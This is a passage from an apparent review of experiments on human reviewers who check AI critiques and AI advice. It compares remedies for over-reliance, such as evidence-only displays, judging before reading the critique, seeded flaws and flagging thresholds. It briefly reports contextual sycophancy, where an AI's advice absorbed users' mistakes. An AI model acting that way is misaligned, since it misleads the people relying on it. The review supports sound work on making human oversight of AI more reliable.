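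Quotations improved people's ratings when the AI was right and didn't make them worse when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts improved ratings more when the AI was right but made them much worse when it was wrong. Telling people how confident the AI was didn't prevent this, even though its confidence was low on every sentence it got wrong. Each display also carried a warning that the information could be misleading.

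Whether to show the AI's verdict therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If these effects held on other material, the AI would have to be right more than about 76% of the time for showing everything to work better than showing only quotations. But on the sentences where the AI was most confident, it was more accurate by itself than people were with any kind of help.

The study can't show which of the two errors the quotations prevented. The AI could be wrong by approving a false sentence, which would lead someone who followed it to miss a flaw, or by objecting to a true one, which would lead them to accept a false flaw. Jain and colleagues pool these cases in both the main results and the appendix. They have the correct label for every sentence, so they could easily separate them. Even then, the results would not show what happens when a critic says nothing, because the AI gave a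 verdict on every sentence.

A code critic could similarly run the function on a path in "/safedir_backup" and show that the file opened, instead of claiming that the prefix test in Section 1 is faulty. The reviewer would still have to decide whether that was a flaw, which takes time. In the fact-checking study, every kind of help made people slower, and search results alone slowed them the most.

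The benefit may also disappear with experience. In a later round, people from the same pool scored 74.1% on the uncertain sentences without help, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues attribute the higher unaided score to practice, although the mix of participants had also changed. Developers who test a critic's display on newcomers should test it again once those people are experienced reviewers.

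Jain and colleagues also used the AI's confidence to decide which sentences people should see. They let the AI alone rate the sentences it was confident about, and sent the other 280 to several people each. When those people had quotations to help them, this method raised accuracy over the whole set from 87.7% to 91.3%. But nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. By our calculation, about 125 of the AI's 236 mistakes were in sentences that no person saw, and these made up roughly three-quarters of the errors that remained.

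### Giving both sides of the argument

A critique usually gives only the case against an answer, so a developer could have a second model write the defence, such as a reply to the false flag about the open file. This should reduce commission errors, but it does little to reduce omission errors, because the second model has no criticism to answer when the critic misses a flaw.

Jain and colleagues found that opposed arguments neither helped nor hurt. Their AI wasn't trained to argue both sides, and people had twice as much to read as in any other group, so they may have ignored the arguments.

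Recchia and colleagues got a slightly better result in the first of their two studies (Section 4). People who only talked to the AI raised the odds they gave its answer about fivefold on average, while those who first read arguments for both answers raised them about threefold. The second group was more accurate when the AI was wrong, though the researchers had not planned this analysis. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the people who read both arguments gave less well-calibrated probabilities, because they were more hesitant to trust an AI that was right three times out of four.

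### Judging before seeing the critique

A reviewer can submit a rating of the answer before reading the critique. This should especially reduce omission errors, because the reviewer finishes looking for flaws before the critic can influence the search (Section 3). It may also help with false flags, since the reviewer has already formed an opinion of the flagged passage.

Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that such measures can reduce over-reliance. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that people in the 2021 study often found the most effective measures frustrating.

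Judging first isn't enough on its own to stop people from trusting an AI's wrong answers. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers gave a first judgment on each of 48 questions, then read an AI's answer and researched it for about 20 minutes. They still became more confident in the AI's wrong answers (Section 4). Every group made a first judgment, so the study can't show whether it helped.

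Reviewers also have to make the first judgment carefully. If they know a critique is coming, they may skim the answer, which would defeat the purpose of judging first. A developer could discourage this by scoring the first ratings, or by withholding the critique on some items without telling reviewers which ones.

The critic shouldn't see the reviewer's first rating either. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied people working on a problem in conversation with an AI. People's mistakes carried over into the AI's advice, which made both the advice and their final work worse. Teaching people about AI and how to prompt it reduced the direct copying of their mistakes but didn't stop mistakes from carrying over.

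People may also stick to their first judgment (Section 3) and so reject true flags. Suppose judging first cut the omission rate with the better critic in Section 7 from 90% to 60%. That would prevent 12 omission errors, but the benefit would disappear if reviewers also rejected 12 more of the critic's 360 true flags.

### Requiring a quotation for every flag

A developer can require the critic to quote the passage behind each flag, and have a program discard any flag whose quotation doesn't match the text. Jain and colleagues used a similar check on the web pages their fact-checker quoted. The check removes flags about passages that don't exist, but not flags that misjudge a real passage. The false flag about the open file would pass, because the critic could quote the function's last line.

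Pointing people to the right place may not make them more critical either. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and online workers on decisions about tutoring, giving them AI suggestions with highlighting, reasoning, both, or only a label. When the AI was wrong, people who saw any of these suggestions made more wrong decisions than people who saw no suggestion. With only a label, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and online workers 76%.

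A quotation from an independent source should be more useful, because it gives the reviewer something to check the critic against. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier study in which explanations made people trust both correct and incorrect AI suggestions more. Clickable sources encouraged people to rely on correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting incorrect ones.

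The rule could increase omission errors because a critic can't quote something that is missing. Omissions were the most common complaint about the summaries in Section 4, and a strict rule would force the critic to drop its flags for them or attach those flags to an irrelevant sentence. The developer could let the critic quote the part of the original text that a summary left out, or the part of the user's request that a program doesn't meet.

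### Reflection prompts, suggested checks and length

A developer can make reviewers stop and think instead of changing the critique. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written drafts and the AI's plans for writing them. Three of the five drafts contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

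According to the paper's summary, asking about assumptions was the most effective way to reduce over-reliance (here, accepting a draft with an error). But the assumptions group differed significantly only from the group that considered changes to the plan, which did worst. None of the three groups with questions differed significantly from the group without them. Wrongful rejections of sound drafts didn't differ significantly between any of the groups, so there was no clear increase in this error.

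An adjusted analysis in the same paper gives the opposite result. The odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were 0.45 times those in the group with no questions. Compared with the raw results, this analysis reverses the order of all four groups, and it also finds the drafts with errors easier to judge than the sound ones, not harder. Swapping the codes for right and wrong answers could produce this pattern, and in that case the questions about assumptions helped. Until Ghosh and colleagues explain the discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

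The drafts came with no critic, so accepting a bad draft was closer to an omission error than a commission error. In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions often led participants to return to source material they had barely looked at. A critic's interface could include a question about which parts of the answer the critique doesn't discuss, to encourage the same behavior.

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave half the freelancers a list of AI-suggested questions to research. Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without. People with the list moved as far toward the AI's wrong answers as the others did, but less far toward its correct ones. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help, so a better list might have worked.

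An explanation's length may also affect whether people notice that it is wrong. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge AI responses to 15 reasoning problems. Seven of the responses had sound reasoning but a wrong conclusion.

| Length of the AI's response | Judged correctly when it was wrong | Judged correctly when it was right |
|---|---|---|
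| Short | 25% | 72% |
| Medium | 54% | 81% |
| Long | 31% | 80% |

A medium-length flag might therefore reduce commission errors by including enough reasoning to expose the mistake but not so much that the reviewer misses it. But there were only seven wrong responses, two or three of each length, so a couple of easy problems could explain the result. These errors were also probably easier to spot than most false flags, because the reasoning contradicted the conclusion (Section 6). The study doesn't show how a critique's length affects people's search for other flaws.

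### Warnings, lessons and bonuses

Telling people that AI makes mistakes is easy, but the results are poor. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) had high-school students solve maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. A randomly chosen group first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it. Students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text didn't significantly reduce that share. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the trial, reading it did lead students to ignore more of the correct recommendations.

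A reviewer who reacted the same way to such a lesson would accept as many false flags as before and reject more true ones. The trial didn't test omission errors, because ChatGPT made a recommendation on every puzzle.

Other teaching may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson on AI helped students manage their use of a language model better in a science task. But encouraging distrust didn't help in a study by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, in which people classified images with advice from an AI that gradually got worse. According to TRR 318, a German research centre, the encouragement tended to lower their performance.

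Paying for accuracy has had mixed results. Jain and colleagues offered to double people's hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. On the sentences the AI got wrong, this raised the accuracy of people working alone from 61% to 67%. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse, at about 40% by the same kind of calculation as before. In Recchia and colleagues' study, some freelancers earned an extra $15 for each question they got right out of 45, but their confidence in the AI's wrong answers rose too.

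The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy raised it from 9% to 16%, still well below the 27% people achieved without AI. A bonus can make people try harder, but it doesn't give them a way to tell good advice from bad.

### Seeding flaws in everyday work

Besides using seeded flaws to measure the two errors (Section 3), a developer can keep adding them to ordinary work and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. This gives reviewers feedback on their omission errors, and the extra flaws give them more reason to keep searching.

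Seeding flaws can add a lot of reviewing time. In Section 5's example, the best critic flagged nothing in 730 answers, 30 of which were flawed, and the reviewer found it worthwhile to search only if more than 10% were flawed. Adding 48 answers with seeded flaws would raise the share to just above 10%. If the reviewer then searched all 778 answers for ten minutes each and found half of the flaws, they would catch 15 real ones. That is about 520 minutes per real flaw, so seeding is worthwhile only if catching a real flaw is worth almost nine hours of reviewing time.

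If every seeded item contains a flaw the critic didn't flag, reviewers may learn to object more readily. They may then accept more false flags and raise more false alarms of their own. The developer should therefore also seed false flags on sound answers, and tell reviewers when they accept one.

Seeded items can also show when reviewers are getting worse, but only if there are enough items. With 50 unflagged flaws, a measured omission rate of 60% could be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

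### Reviewing a sample without the critic

A developer can have other people review a random sample of the answers without seeing the critiques. This catches some flaws in the sample that the critic and the first reviewer both missed, and it can reveal false flaws that the first reviewer accepted. It doesn't correct the ratings of answers outside the sample, but it shows the developer how far to trust them.

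A check by people working without AI can be valuable. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, ten people worked with no AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as those who saw the AI's answers, but the two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study. Two others scored 50% and 58%, so a developer should choose these reviewers carefully.

Flaws are rare in answers where a good critic reports no flaws, and unaided reviewers miss some of them. In Section 5's example, a random sample of 100 of the 730 answers in which the critic reported no flaws would contain about four flaws, and a reviewer who finds half of them would report two. The developer would need a much larger sample to estimate the omission rate.

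It may be best not to ask people to judge outputs unaided straight after working with a critic. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people who checked information with an AI over four weeks. Their accuracy without the AI declined, most sharply on items they judged immediately after using it. Fatigue may explain some of this decline.

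Having several people review with the same aid is a weaker check, but it can still help. When about six people rated each uncertain sentence with Jain and colleagues' quotations, individuals were right 75.1% of the time and the majority 84.5%. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The raters saw no verdict, and a shared one might have made their mistakes more alike.

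### Moving the critic's threshold

Changing the critic's threshold, meaning how sure it must be before it shows a flag, trades one error for the other (Section 7). The best setting depends on the reviewers as well as the critic. Let p be the probability that a flag is true, s the share of true flags that reviewers reject, and c the harm of an omission error relative to a commission error. With m and a as in Section 3, showing the flag does more good than harm if

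p × c × (m − s) > (1 − p) × a

The left side is the expected harm the flag prevents, since m − s is the share of real flaws that reviewers catch only because of the flag. The right side is the expected harm it causes. The formula leaves out the time spent checking.

| Reviewers and stakes (invented) | m | s | a | c | Show the flag if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search little, both errors equally harmful | 90% | 5% | 50% | 1 | 37% |
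| Search little, omission three times as harmful | 90% | 5% | 50% | 3 | 16% |
| Search well, both errors equally harmful | 50% | 5% | 50% | 1 | 53% |
| Search little and accept most false flags | 90% | 5% | 90% | 1 | 51% |

A developer who sets the threshold using only the critic's accuracy will therefore set it wrongly for some reviewers. Changing the threshold also changes how people use the critic. False alarms can make people less willing to rely on an aid, both when it raises an alarm and when it doesn't (Section 2), so a lower threshold might make reviewers search more and dismiss more true flags. The developer would need to remeasure m, s and a after each change.

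### The remedies compared

"Expected" marks an effect that follows from how the remedy works but that the studies above did not measure directly. "Pooled" means a study combined wrong approvals with wrong objections.

| Remedy | Effect on omission errors | Effect on commission errors | Cost or missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence without a verdict | Pooled: no harm when the AI was wrong | Pooled: no harm when the AI was wrong | Slower; no clear benefit for practised raters; silence not tested |
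| Arguments for both sides | Little expected | Fewer expected; pooled results disagree | More reading; less confidence in correct advice |
| Judging before the critique | Fewer expected | Some reduction in over-reliance on advice | Takes longer; may lead to rejected true flags; effect on silence not measured |
| A quotation for every flag | More expected, if the critic drops flags about missing content | Fewer expected for invented passages only | Effect of the rule on reviewers not measured |
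| Reflection prompts | No significant change from no prompt; analyses conflict | Not measured with a critic | Extra effort |
| Medium-length explanations | Not measured | Possibly fewer | Only 24 people and seven wrong responses |
| A short text about AI's limits | Not measured | No significant change in wrong advice followed | More correct advice ignored |
| Bonuses for accuracy | Pooled: little or no protection | Pooled: little or no protection | Extra pay |
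| Seeded flaws with feedback | Fewer expected | More expected, unless false flags are seeded too | Reviewing time; size of the effect not measured |
| A sample without the critic | Finds some in the sample | Finds some in the sample | Other answers unchanged; needs a large sample |
| Lower flagging threshold | Fewer expected | More expected | Reviewers' response to each setting not measured |
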